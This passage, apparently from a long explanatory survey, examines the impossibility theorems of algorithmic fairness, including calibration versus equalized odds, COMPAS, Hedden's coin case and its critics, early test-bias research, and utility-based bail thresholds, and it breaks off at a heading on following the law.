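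$$\frac{4\gamma}{D} - \frac{4\gamma^2}{D^2},$$

as long as $\gamma$ is no more than half of $D$. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, 75% of pairs are allowed. For the 30-point gap in the two-group example, it is 56%.

These shares sound high partly because they include useless tools, such as one that flags people by tossing a coin. Equal accuracy is also much easier to achieve than equal precision. The equalized-odds tool in the table above classifies 80% of people correctly in both groups, but its precision is 80% in one and 50% in the other.

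Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for precision, so they counted the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfy the conditions. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. They regard differences of 10 to 15 points as common in practice.

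The 30-point gap in the two-group example is harder to accommodate. With equal precision and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, the false positive rates differ by

$$0.6 \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

At 80% precision, the difference is 15 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take a precision of 92%. Alternatively, the tool could flag fewer people. At 80% precision, the difference stays within 5 points if the tool catches no more than 27% of reoffenders. Bell and colleagues also find that fairness is easier to achieve when a programme has few places to fill. However, their three conditions, unlike calibration, do not limit differences among the people left unflagged.

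They tested these ideas on 16 prediction tasks from five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and US census data from New York. For each task, they asked whether any list of a given length could meet all three conditions, including equal precision, when 30% of the people on it were wrongly selected. They also summarized results for 16 pairings of an outcome with a trait such as sex or race. A fair list existed at every length for eight pairings, at some lengths for six and at no length for two.

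The size of the base-rate gap did not fully determine whether a fair list existed. For an outcome related to travel time in the New York data, base rates differed by up to 21 points between racial groups, yet fair lists could cover up to 55% of people. For a result on the Ukrainian-language exam, the gap was only 7 points (4% for girls and 11% for boys), but no fair list existed. Bell and colleagues report that fair lists are generally easier to find when base rates are near 50%.

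These experiments show that fair lists exist, but not that anyone could find them in practice. An optimization program chose the lists using everyone's true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict. The researchers also sampled the larger datasets to keep the computation manageable. Their work narrows the conflict for groups with similar base rates, but it does not show how often a trained model would meet all the conditions. More recent research has focused on managing the remaining gaps. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2025 method by Zehlike and colleagues that adjusts an algorithm towards the user's preferred balance of calibration and equal treatment.

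### Demographic parity and equalized odds

With a tolerance, the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds can be much milder than the conflict with calibration. Smola and Smola prove that, in each group,

$$|\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}| \le \frac{\text{gap in shares flagged} + \text{larger gap in error rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}}.$$

The left side measures how informative the flags are. The equalized-odds tool in the two-group example is exactly at this limit. Its only gap is the 18-point difference between the shares of the two groups it flags, which is the smallest gap possible for flags this informative.

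For COMPAS, the minimum the gaps must add up to is about 3.5 points, because its true and false positive rates differ by less than 0.3 in each group and the base rates are 12 points apart. The actual gaps were 24 points in the share flagged and 21 points in error rates. Smola and Smola fitted their own decision rules to COMPAS data and came close to the theoretical limit, which suggests that most of these gaps were avoidable. But avoiding them would have made precision less equal. If white defendants had faced the same error rates as Black defendants, precision would have been 63% for Black defendants and 51% for white defendants, instead of 63% and 59%.

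### Longer checklists and a single measure of fairness

Smola and Smola's recent "Pokémon theorem" extends the impossibility results in another direction, to every finite checklist of fairness criteria. Each criterion requires the average of some function of people's records to be the same in two groups. If the groups' records have different distributions but satisfy every criterion on the list, they always violate another criterion of the same kind. The proof assumes a collection of functions rich enough to detect any difference between two distributions.

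Suppose everyone in one group has two prior arrests, while half of the other group has one and half has three. The groups pass a test that compares average arrests but fail one that compares the share with at least three. Using more tests catches more differences, but for any finite set of tests, some pair of groups will pass them all and still differ. This is true even when base rates are equal, where the earlier impossibility theorems don't apply.

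The Pokémon theorem shows that passing every criterion on a list cannot prove that two groups have the same distribution, not that the criteria conflict. The extra criterion in the proof measures the difference assumed at the start, which may have nothing to do with fairness. The problem disappears when finitely many checks are enough to compare the distributions. COMPAS has ten scores, so comparing the share of each group above nine cutoffs establishes whether the scores have the same distribution. Smola and Smola also show that adding well-chosen criteria leaves a smaller and smaller difference undetected. On COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria.

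In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) argues that even one measure of fairness conflicts with accuracy. The measure is the ratio $r$ of the average loss from a tool's decisions outside some subgroup to the average loss inside it. The loss can be any non-negative number, such as the error rate. If the lowest achievable loss inside the subgroup is $c^*>0$ and the subgroup makes up a share $q$ of the population, then the overall loss is at least $r\,c^*$ when $r\le 1$ and at least $(1-q)\,r\,c^*$ when $r>1$.

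Perfect equality means $r=1$, so the overall cost must be at least $c^*$. In the two-group example, the original tool, with 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate, is wrong about 20% of the high-rate group and 8% of the low-rate group, or 14% overall. If no tool can have an error rate below 20% for the high-rate group, then equal error rates require an overall error rate of at least 20%. The designer would have to make the tool less accurate for the low-rate group without making it more accurate for the high-rate group.

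This widens the conflict because it involves only one criterion and does not depend on base rates. But Than's summary that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" goes too far. When both groups are equally hard to predict, a tool can equalize their costs without losing accuracy. The tradeoff comes from unequal difficulty, not from uncertainty alone. Than proves the same bound for a limited class of models, where $c^*$ is the lowest cost that any model in the class can achieve for the subgroup. In that case, a more flexible model or better data about the subgroup could reduce the problem.

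Than's theorem about learning from finite data is less convincing. It concerns yes-or-no predictions where a perfect rule exists, and it uses the ratio of the two groups' error rates, with the denominator kept at or above a chosen floor. For any learning method, there is a case where the expected ratio is at least 1/4. But a ratio of 1 means equal error rates, so a method that treated both groups identically could satisfy this bound. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, because a lower bound on overall error grows with the floor. The floor is part of Than's measure of fairness and doesn't affect a method's actual errors, so this bound doesn't show that stricter fairness slows learning.

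### When people respond to the classifier

A classifier can change base rates. For example, a tax authority's audit rules may affect how many people pay their taxes. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who consider how a classifier will treat them before deciding whether to comply with a rule. Here the property is compliance, and a positive decision is one that favours the person, such as a decision not to audit them.

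Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. People therefore comply if

$$\text{stakes} \times (\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}) \ge \text{cost of complying},$$

where the stakes are the value of a favourable decision over an unfavourable one. Each group's base rate is the share of its members for whom this holds, so a designer can change it by changing the stakes.

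Penn and Patty prove that an informative classifier can always achieve both equalized odds and equal precision if the designer may set different stakes for each group. The designer first equalizes the error rates by making some decisions at random, then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate, without having to discourage anyone from complying.

In one of their examples, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. With no incentives, 50% of the lower-cost group and 16% of the higher-cost group comply. If the true and false positive rates are 80% and 20%, increasing the stakes for the higher-cost group by about 1.7 units raises its compliance to 50%, but the same decision then has larger consequences for that group than for the other.

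Whether unequal stakes are necessary depends on how the difficulty of complying is distributed within each group. If complying is harder for one group across the whole distribution, as in this example, equal stakes always leave that group with a lower base rate. Otherwise, some level of equal stakes produces equal base rates, but that level may reward people for breaking the rule. Penn and Patty give one example where equal stakes raise compliance to 84% in both groups, and another where the only equal stakes that equalize base rates reduce compliance to 16%.

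Penn and Patty's result narrows the conflict between the original criteria, but it conflicts with a further requirement, that equal decisions have equal consequences. It also holds only if people know how the classifier will treat them and can change the behaviour it predicts. Those conditions may be reasonable for tax compliance, but Penn and Patty exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history, which no incentive can change.

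## Do the theorems show that fairness is incoherent?

The theorems prove that certain criteria conflict. Some researchers have drawn the stronger conclusion that fairness itself has contradictory requirements. Richard Berk and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2018 that complete race or gender neutrality is unachievable. The stronger conclusion follows only if each of the conflicting criteria is necessary for fairness, so that any system violating it is unfair. If one of them is not necessary, the theorems show only that a fair system will sometimes violate it.

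### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden tests that premise in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) by looking for an algorithm that is clearly fair and checking which criteria it violates. Any criterion it violates cannot be necessary for fairness. People disagree about whether any real risk tool is fair, so Hedden invents a case.

Each person in a population receives a random coin and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. An algorithm predicts whether each person's coin will land heads on a single toss. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms and uses only relevant information, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

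In Hedden's small version, each room has 20 people. In room A, twelve people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, room A has nine heads among the twelve people and one among the eight, while room B has six heads in the 0.6 group and four in the 0.4 group. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but most other statistics differ.

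| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

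Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature. The algorithm violates ten of them, including demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room.

The impossibility theorems do not apply here because the base rates are equal, which makes this result more surprising. The error rates differ because most of the coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5, so their flips are easy to predict, while those in room B have a chance close to 0.5. The algorithm applies the same cutoff in both rooms, but error rates also depend on how far each person's chance of heads is from the cutoff.

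Hedden argues that the algorithm would not treat anyone differently because of their room even if we attached prizes and penalties to its predictions. This is his reply to the objection that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair because nothing depends on it. We could also replace the coins with defendants, send them to two rooms at random, and use any calibrated tool to predict reoffending. If one room happened to receive more borderline cases, its error rates would be different. The defendants may have suffered injustice in how they came to have their records, but the tool would not be treating them unfairly on the basis of their room.

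Hedden argues briefly for calibration on the grounds that, without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Hedden also describes a case where calibration conflicts with another plausible requirement, that an algorithm not use group membership. In this case, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in room A and 0.3 for everyone in room B, so a calibrated algorithm has to use group membership. Hedden would rather give up the other requirement than calibration. But the case shows that rejecting the other ten criteria does not remove every apparent dilemma.

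### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) makes the main published objection. Tossing a coin a thousand times could establish its bias, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so a risk tool has to rely on other people's records. The paper compares setting a driver's insurance premium from that driver's own history with setting it from the accidents of other people of a similar age and sex. Using other people's accidents arguably violates a duty to treat people as individuals.

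Viganò and colleagues think large enough benefits can outweigh this wrong, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups. They suggest that equalized odds could make it proportionate. A criterion might then be necessary for COMPAS even if it is unnecessary for coins. They claim only that the coin case does not rule this out, and do not claim to have shown which criterion, if any, makes the harm proportionate.

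In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher responds with a different coin case. He imagines that a factory makes coins in batches, with the same bias throughout each batch, and that each coin's label comes from tosses of other coins in its batch. A government has decided to allocate scarce goods by lottery and uses the coins to run it. The labels now depend on data about other cases, but the unequal error rates still seem harmless.

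This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Viganò and colleagues say the source of the data matters morally for people but not for coins. Hedden's version with real defendants is a better answer. A tool that judges defendants by other people's records may wrong all of them, but unequal error rates between two randomly assigned rooms do not seem to make that wrong any worse.

However, race is not like a randomly assigned room. Hedden acknowledges that race has been a basis for oppression and influences people's records and behaviour. Someone could accept the whole coin argument and still hold that fairness requires equal error rates between groups with that kind of history.

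Other philosophers have used Hedden's method against calibration. In Fleisher's example, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black residents. Leaving a house with lead paint untreated could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score of 10. Among houses that score 10, those of Black homeowners are then more likely to contain lead than those of white homeowners. This violates calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden's claim concerns predictions, and Hedden could reply that this score is really a decision to treat every house.

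Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias, and sees no good reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that violating calibration is unfair in some settings and not in others, so an example from one setting cannot establish a general rule. By contrast, Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends equal predictive values across groups as a single criterion for fair procedures. The coin algorithm violates that criterion, since its "heads" predictions are correct 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other. Anyone who accepts the criterion has to explain why reading the labels is discriminatory.

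Replacing calibration with something weaker does not necessarily avoid the impossibility theorems. Benjamin Eva has proposed "base rate tracking", which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The coin algorithm satisfies this, because both rooms have an average score of 0.5. But *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking also conflicts with equalized odds.

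The balance conditions from Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem make the reason easy to see. If people with the property average $x$ in both groups and people without it average $y$, a group with base rate $p$ has an average score of $y+p(x-y)$. The gap between two groups' averages is therefore

$$(p_1-p_2)(x-y).$$

Base rate tracking requires this to equal $p_1-p_2$. When the base rates differ, $x-y$ must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

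Using a different kind of criterion can also create new conflicts. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* argues that, in some realistic circumstances, any algorithm that satisfies this criterion will violate both equalized odds and equal precision.

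### What the criteria assume about the data

Some disagreements about fairness criteria are really disagreements about facts. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a student's potential, from the available measurements, such as grades. They call these the construct space and the observed space. A decision rule $f$ is fair by their definition if people who are similar in the construct space receive similar decisions:

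$$d_P(x,y)\le\varepsilon \implies d_O(f(x),f(y))\le\varepsilon'.$$

Here $d_P$ measures how much two people differ in the qualities that matter, $d_O$ measures how much their outcomes differ, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are chosen tolerances.

An algorithm has access only to the measurements. Friedler and colleagues show that fairness in this sense can be guaranteed only if the measurements closely match the underlying qualities, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". Methods for preventing discrimination between groups instead assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities for the task even if their measurements differ.

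Suppose a university admits everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam, and 30% of one group and 20% of another reach that score. If the exam measures ability accurately, the university is treating equally able applicants alike, and demographic parity, which requires equal admission rates, would make it treat some of them differently. If the groups are equally able and the exam understates the ability of the lower-scoring group, the university is rejecting some applicants who are as able as others it admits. Equal admission rates would then be closer to what Friedler and colleagues call fair. Two people with the same conception of fairness could therefore disagree about demographic parity because they disagree about whether the exam is accurate.

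Exam scores alone cannot settle that disagreement, because nobody observes ability directly. A better measure of ability might help, but part of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect exam. Someone might accept that the exam is accurate, blame the gap on unequal schools, and believe that universities have a duty to compensate for it.

### Unequal error rates as a warning

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that error rates are relevant to fairness, but she does not require them to be equal. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) discusses two main types of measure, which correspond to the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. According to Fleisher, Hellman thinks calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, while error rates concern what we should do. On this view, a judge could trust a score as evidence about a defendant and still doubt that it justifies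 detention.

Hellman emphasizes the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which may show the relative weight a system gives to each kind of mistake. In ProPublica's counts, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). That looks like a greater tolerance for needless detention when the defendant is Black. As Hedden notes, though, Hellman regards unequal ratios only as potential evidence of unfairness. The coin case supports this caution, because the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the algorithm uses the same cutoff for everybody.

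Hellman has also argued that acting on data shaped by past injustice can compound that injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that this account cannot explain the moral difference between a policing algorithm that relies on crime records and one that processes video. Past injustice contributes to unequal crime rates, so it affects what both systems detect.

Robert Long is more sceptical about error rates. According to Fleisher, Long's *Fairness in Machine Learning* describes cases of "leveling down", where a designer equalizes false positive rates by making some people worse off and nobody better off. In the earlier two-group example, wrongly flagging another 120 people in the low-rate group would raise its false positive rate from 5% to the high-rate group's 20%. No one in the high-rate group would benefit, and it is hard to see how the change would be fairer to anyone.

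Fleisher accepts such cases but holds that unequal error rates can still be good evidence of unfairness, even when forcing them to be equal is a bad remedy. Fleisher calls such a remedy "news management" because it changes the evidence without removing the cause of the unfairness.

Fleisher considers the gap in false positive rates strong evidence of unfairness in the COMPAS case because it shows who suffers from unnecessary detention. Fleisher thinks it outweighs the evidence of fairness from calibration. Part of the gap comes from different re-arrest rates, which Fleisher attributes to unjust social conditions, such as unequal economic opportunities or biased policing. Hedden would say that this kind of unfairness lies in society and not necessarily in the algorithm. Fleisher thinks separating the two is a mistake because a system's fairness depends on where and how people use it.

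An example by Clinton Castro supports Fleisher on this point. A court uses risk scores to offer free anger-management counselling to defendants who might commit violent offences. Men commit more of these offences, so the court makes the offer to a larger share of the men who would not have offended than of the women who would not have. The error rates have the same pattern as in COMPAS, but few people would object, because a mistake gives someone free counselling instead of keeping them in jail.

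### Comparing similar people

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) tries to keep both equalized odds and equal precision by using matching, a statistical technique that compares members of two groups who are alike in other relevant ways. With perfect matching, a fair system should satisfy both criteria and an unfair one should violate both to the same extent.

This agrees with the intuition behind the coin case. Two people with the same label always get the same score, so a matched comparison would show no unfairness. But no label appears in both rooms, so in practice nobody in one room can be matched with anyone in the other.

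*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 8,732 COMPAS records. The researchers measured violations of equalized odds by adding the gaps in true and false positive rates, which came to 42 percentage points. The gap in precision was 5 points, 37 points less. They then sampled pairs of Black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. In this sample, the equalized odds total fell to 14 points and the precision gap to 3, a difference of 11.

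Matching therefore reduced the conflict without removing it. When the researchers matched only on broad categories of age and prior convictions, the disagreement was 22 points. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate in every sample, matched or not. The matched sample was also unusual, since some records appeared in it up to seven times and 51% of the defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data.

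The choice of characteristics to match on also matters. Matching on prior convictions treats them as a legitimate reason for different scores. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the comparison will hide some of the unfairness it should detect. Friedler and colleagues' question about how well the data reflect reality therefore applies to matching.

### Looking beyond the algorithm

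Another approach is to use separate criteria for the fairness of predictions and the fairness of what people do with them, as Beigang (2022) suggests in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. Hedden makes a similar distinction with an analogy to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but cost poor drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge simple and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate risk score and change how it responds to high scores.

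Hedden admits that this division of labour often fails in practice, because the company that designs a risk tool does not control courts or taxes. Sometimes the effects of a fair algorithm are good reason to change or abandon it. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, also reject the idea that engineers should care only about a model's performance and leave social costs to policymakers. They argue that predictions are subject to a standard of justice separate from the standards for decisions.

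Ben Green argues that the formal framing is too narrow, and that comparing error rates distracts from the unequal conditions in which an institution makes its decisions. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) similarly argues that the debate about making algorithms fair is misguided, because algorithms' statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

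If Green and Narayanan are right, a theorem about error rates cannot show that a just bail system is impossible, because justice in bail depends on much more than those rates. But an official who keeps using risk scores must decide which mistakes to tolerate. Penn and Patty point out that avoiding the statistical conflict does not remove the underlying tradeoffs.

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach offer a middle position. They treat fairness as a contested concept and each criterion as an attempt to measure it. Social scientists have long checked measures of things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, for reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). If two intelligence tests rank people differently, one test may be poor, or the tests may measure different abilities that both go by the name "intelligence".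 The disagreement would not by itself show that the idea of intelligence is contradictory. Similarly, a conflict between fairness criteria does not by itself show that the idea of fairness is contradictory.

### Part of the concept, evidence or proxy

These arguments suggest testing any formal condition by asking whether it is part of the concept, evidence for it, or a proxy that fails in known cases.

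A condition is constitutive of fairness if nothing can violate it and still be fair. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that a condition is constitutive, so Hedden can use an unrealistic case. A complete definition must also be sufficient, meaning that everything satisfying it is fair. An example from Eva shows that calibration is not sufficient. Suppose 10% of borrowers default in one zip code and 30% in another, with no racial difference within either. A bank wants to reject Black applicants, most of whom live in the second zip code, so it ignores applicants' incomes and uses the zip code default rates as its scores. The scores are calibrated for both races, but the bank is discriminating.

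Some philosophers say that a criterion can be constitutive of fairness in one setting and irrelevant in another. Fleisher discusses Michele Loi and colleagues' example of a programme that gives cash to students at risk of dropping out, where fairness seems to require equal error rates for Black and white students. Fleisher replies that the school might fairly give extra help to Black students to redress past wrongs, which would make the rates unequal. This counterexample works only for people who think affirmative action is fair. Fleisher also suggests giving cash to every student, but that would not violate the criterion, because the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups.

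Violating a fairness criterion can be evidence of unfairness even if some fair systems violate it and some unfair systems satisfy it. A suspect's fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's weapon can be stolen. A violation is evidence of unfairness if it is more likely in an unfair system than in a fair one, given what else we know. An auditor who knows that base rates differ should expect even a fair, calibrated score to produce unequal error rates, so finding them is weak evidence of unfairness. It would be stronger evidence if the groups had similar distributions of risk.

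A proxy is a condition that people measure or enforce in place of the concept. It can work well within limits, but its users need to know where it fails. Ferrara describes how demographic parity can fail when a model favours a group on one characteristic and penalizes it on another. The two biases can cancel out in the overall selection rate, even though individuals still face different rules.

Ferrara proposes instead calculating how much each characteristic contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. But the coin algorithm would fail this test even though it is fair. The label determines the whole score, and no label appears in both rooms, so the second model could predict everyone's room perfectly.

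The implications of an impossibility theorem for fairness depend on the kind of conditions it concerns. If two constitutive conditions conflict, fairness has incompatible requirements in those cases. If the conditions are evidence of fairness, a fair system can fail one of them, just as an innocent suspect can have evidence against them. If they are proxies, the designer has to work out which is less likely to fail in the given setting. Calibration has the best claim to be constitutive, but that claim is disputed, and the coin case is a strong argument against treating equalized odds or demographic parity as necessary for all groups. The theorems therefore do not show that fairness is incoherent. That would require a separate moral argument that at least two of the conflicting criteria are necessary in the same case.

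## How have people chosen among the fairness criteria?

Officials who use risk scores have to pick a fairness criterion, or decide to do without one, even though philosophers have not settled that argument. American researchers who studied educational and employment tests faced the same choice fifty years ago and never agreed. More recent attempts to choose have relied on estimates of how much harm each kind of error does, on discrimination law, on surveys and on flowcharts.

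### The precedent in testing

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money. People soon asked whether using standardized tests broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes the decade of research that followed.

T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Under this definition, a test is biased if a line that predicts college grades from test scores consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for one group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they went on to earn.

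Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still select too few people from one group. He wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. COMPAS does badly by this standard, although its precision is similar for both races. In ProPublica's counts, it flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who were re-arrested, but only 88 white defendants for every 100 who were re-arrested.

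In the same year, Richard Darlington rewrote these ideas as conditions on correlations, which made them easy to compare. Let $\rho_{AY}$ be the correlation between group and outcome, and $\rho_{SY}$ the correlation between test score and outcome. Each condition requires a different correlation between group and score. The last column gives the required correlation when $\rho_{AY}=0.2$ and $\rho_{SY}=0.5$.

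| Condition | Closest modern criterion | Required correlation | Example |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cleary's | Calibration | $\rho_{AY}/\rho_{SY}$ | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | None | $\rho_{AY}$ | 0.2 |
| Darlington's | Equalized odds | $\rho_{AY}\times\rho_{SY}$ | 0.1 |
| No correlation | Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Kleinberg and his co-authors found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later. Thorndike's condition falls between Cleary's and Darlington's, but Darlington doubted that a compromise would satisfy anyone.

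By 1976 test researchers had also described equal true positive rates, equal precision and equalized odds. Then the work nearly stopped. Several of the researchers concluded that each definition contained a value judgement and that there was no statistical basis for choosing between them. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. Cole added that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness meant.

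Test makers still use one narrower method, which flags individual questions for review when people of equal ability answer them correctly at different rates depending on their group.

The US Employment Service picked a criterion without public debate. In 1981 it began "race-norming", which replaced each applicant's score with a percentile rank within their ethnic group. A single cutoff on these ranks selects the same share of every group, so race-norming enforces demographic parity. The practice became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

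### Weighing the cost of each error

Two of the test researchers, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, had suggested in 1976 that institutions should stop looking for the right parity condition and maximize expected utility, counting reduced disadvantage as a benefit. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, took a similar approach to bail. Let $d=1$ if a court detains a defendant and $d=0$ if not, and let $Y=1$ if the defendant would commit a violent crime if released. The utility of a detention rule is

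$$u = \mathbb{E}[Yd] - c\,\mathbb{E}[d],$$

where $c$ is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If $c=0.5$, preventing one crime is worth detaining two people.

Detaining somebody whose risk is $p$ adds $p-c$ to the total, so the best rule detains everyone with a risk of at least $c$, whatever their group. The paper proves that the best rule satisfying demographic parity or equal false positive rates also uses risk thresholds, but the thresholds generally differ between groups. A court following such a rule might release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk.

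The two-group example shows which decisions follow from the method. In it, 500 people in the high-rate group and 200 in the low-rate group have a calibrated score of 0.8, and everyone else has a score of 0.2 or 0.05, depending on their group. The table compares a single threshold with two ways of equalizing false positive rates. Its figures are based on the assumption that every offence in the example is a crime worth preventing, and the high-rate group's figure comes first.

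| Rule | People detained | False positive rate | Utility if $c=0.5$ | Utility if $c=0.7$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single threshold | 500 / 200 | 20% / 5% | 210 | 70 |
| Detain more of the low-rate group | 500 / 326 | 20% / 20% | 153 | −12 |
| Detain fewer of the high-rate group | 125 / 200 | 5% / 5% | 98 | 33 |

If $c=0.5$, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to detain another 126 people from the low-rate group, chosen at random from those with a score of 0.05. About 120 of them would not have reoffended. If $c=0.7$, releasing 375 high-scoring people from the high-rate group is better, and about 300 of them would reoffend. A court would find either policy hard to explain to the people it affects.

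However, a single threshold can produce results that few people would accept. If $c$ is 0.15, everyone in the high-rate group is above the threshold, including the 500 people with a score of 0.2. The court would detain all 1,000 people in that group and only 200 from the other, so the false positive rates would be 100% and 5%. Nobody can measure $c$ precisely, but a small change in it would decide whether those 500 people go to jail.

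Corbett-Davies, Pierson and their co-authors estimated how each criterion would affect detention and violent crime, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. They trained a new model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years, then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. Under demographic parity, 17% of those detained were people whom a single risk threshold for everyone would have released, and violent crime by released defendants was an estimated 9% higher than under that threshold. With equal false positive rates, the figures were 14% and 7%. When detention rates had to be equal only among people with similar numbers of prior convictions, they were 10% and 4%.

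The single threshold had drawbacks too. It would have detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it would have detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These figures depend on which defendants and crimes the data include. The researchers included re-arrested defendants no matter how briefly they had been followed, but included others only if they had spent two full years out of custody. This kind of rule inflates the re-arrest rate, and Barenstein criticized ProPublica for using a similar one. The estimates also count only crimes that led to an arrest, although the researchers argue that police bias affects arrests for violent crime less than arrests for minor offences.

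The formula also treats every detention as equally harmful, whereas jailing a child's only carer does more damage than jailing somebody with no dependants. The paper acknowledges this and suggests ways to make errors less harmful without separate thresholds. Courts could collect better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

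Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extended the argument to the rule that an algorithm should ignore traits such as race and sex. Women commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike, though they accept exceptions. For example, a university may benefit from a diverse class, which it cannot achieve by judging each applicant in isolation.

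Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) published a much longer version under the same title. They study policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other feasible policy is better under every set of priorities being considered. Suppose everyone involved in college admissions wants a class that is both well prepared and diverse, but they disagree about how much each quality matters. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that another policy would beat on both counts. One prominent definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

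This argument against enforcing a criterion for its own sake is strong when people agree on the goals, but weaker when they disagree about what counts as a goal. Somebody who thinks that needlessly jailing more people of one race is wrong in itself would reject any list of priorities that leaves out that wrong. One could add it to the utility function, but that requires a number for how bad the disparity is, and people who argue about equalized odds already disagree about that.

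### Following the law

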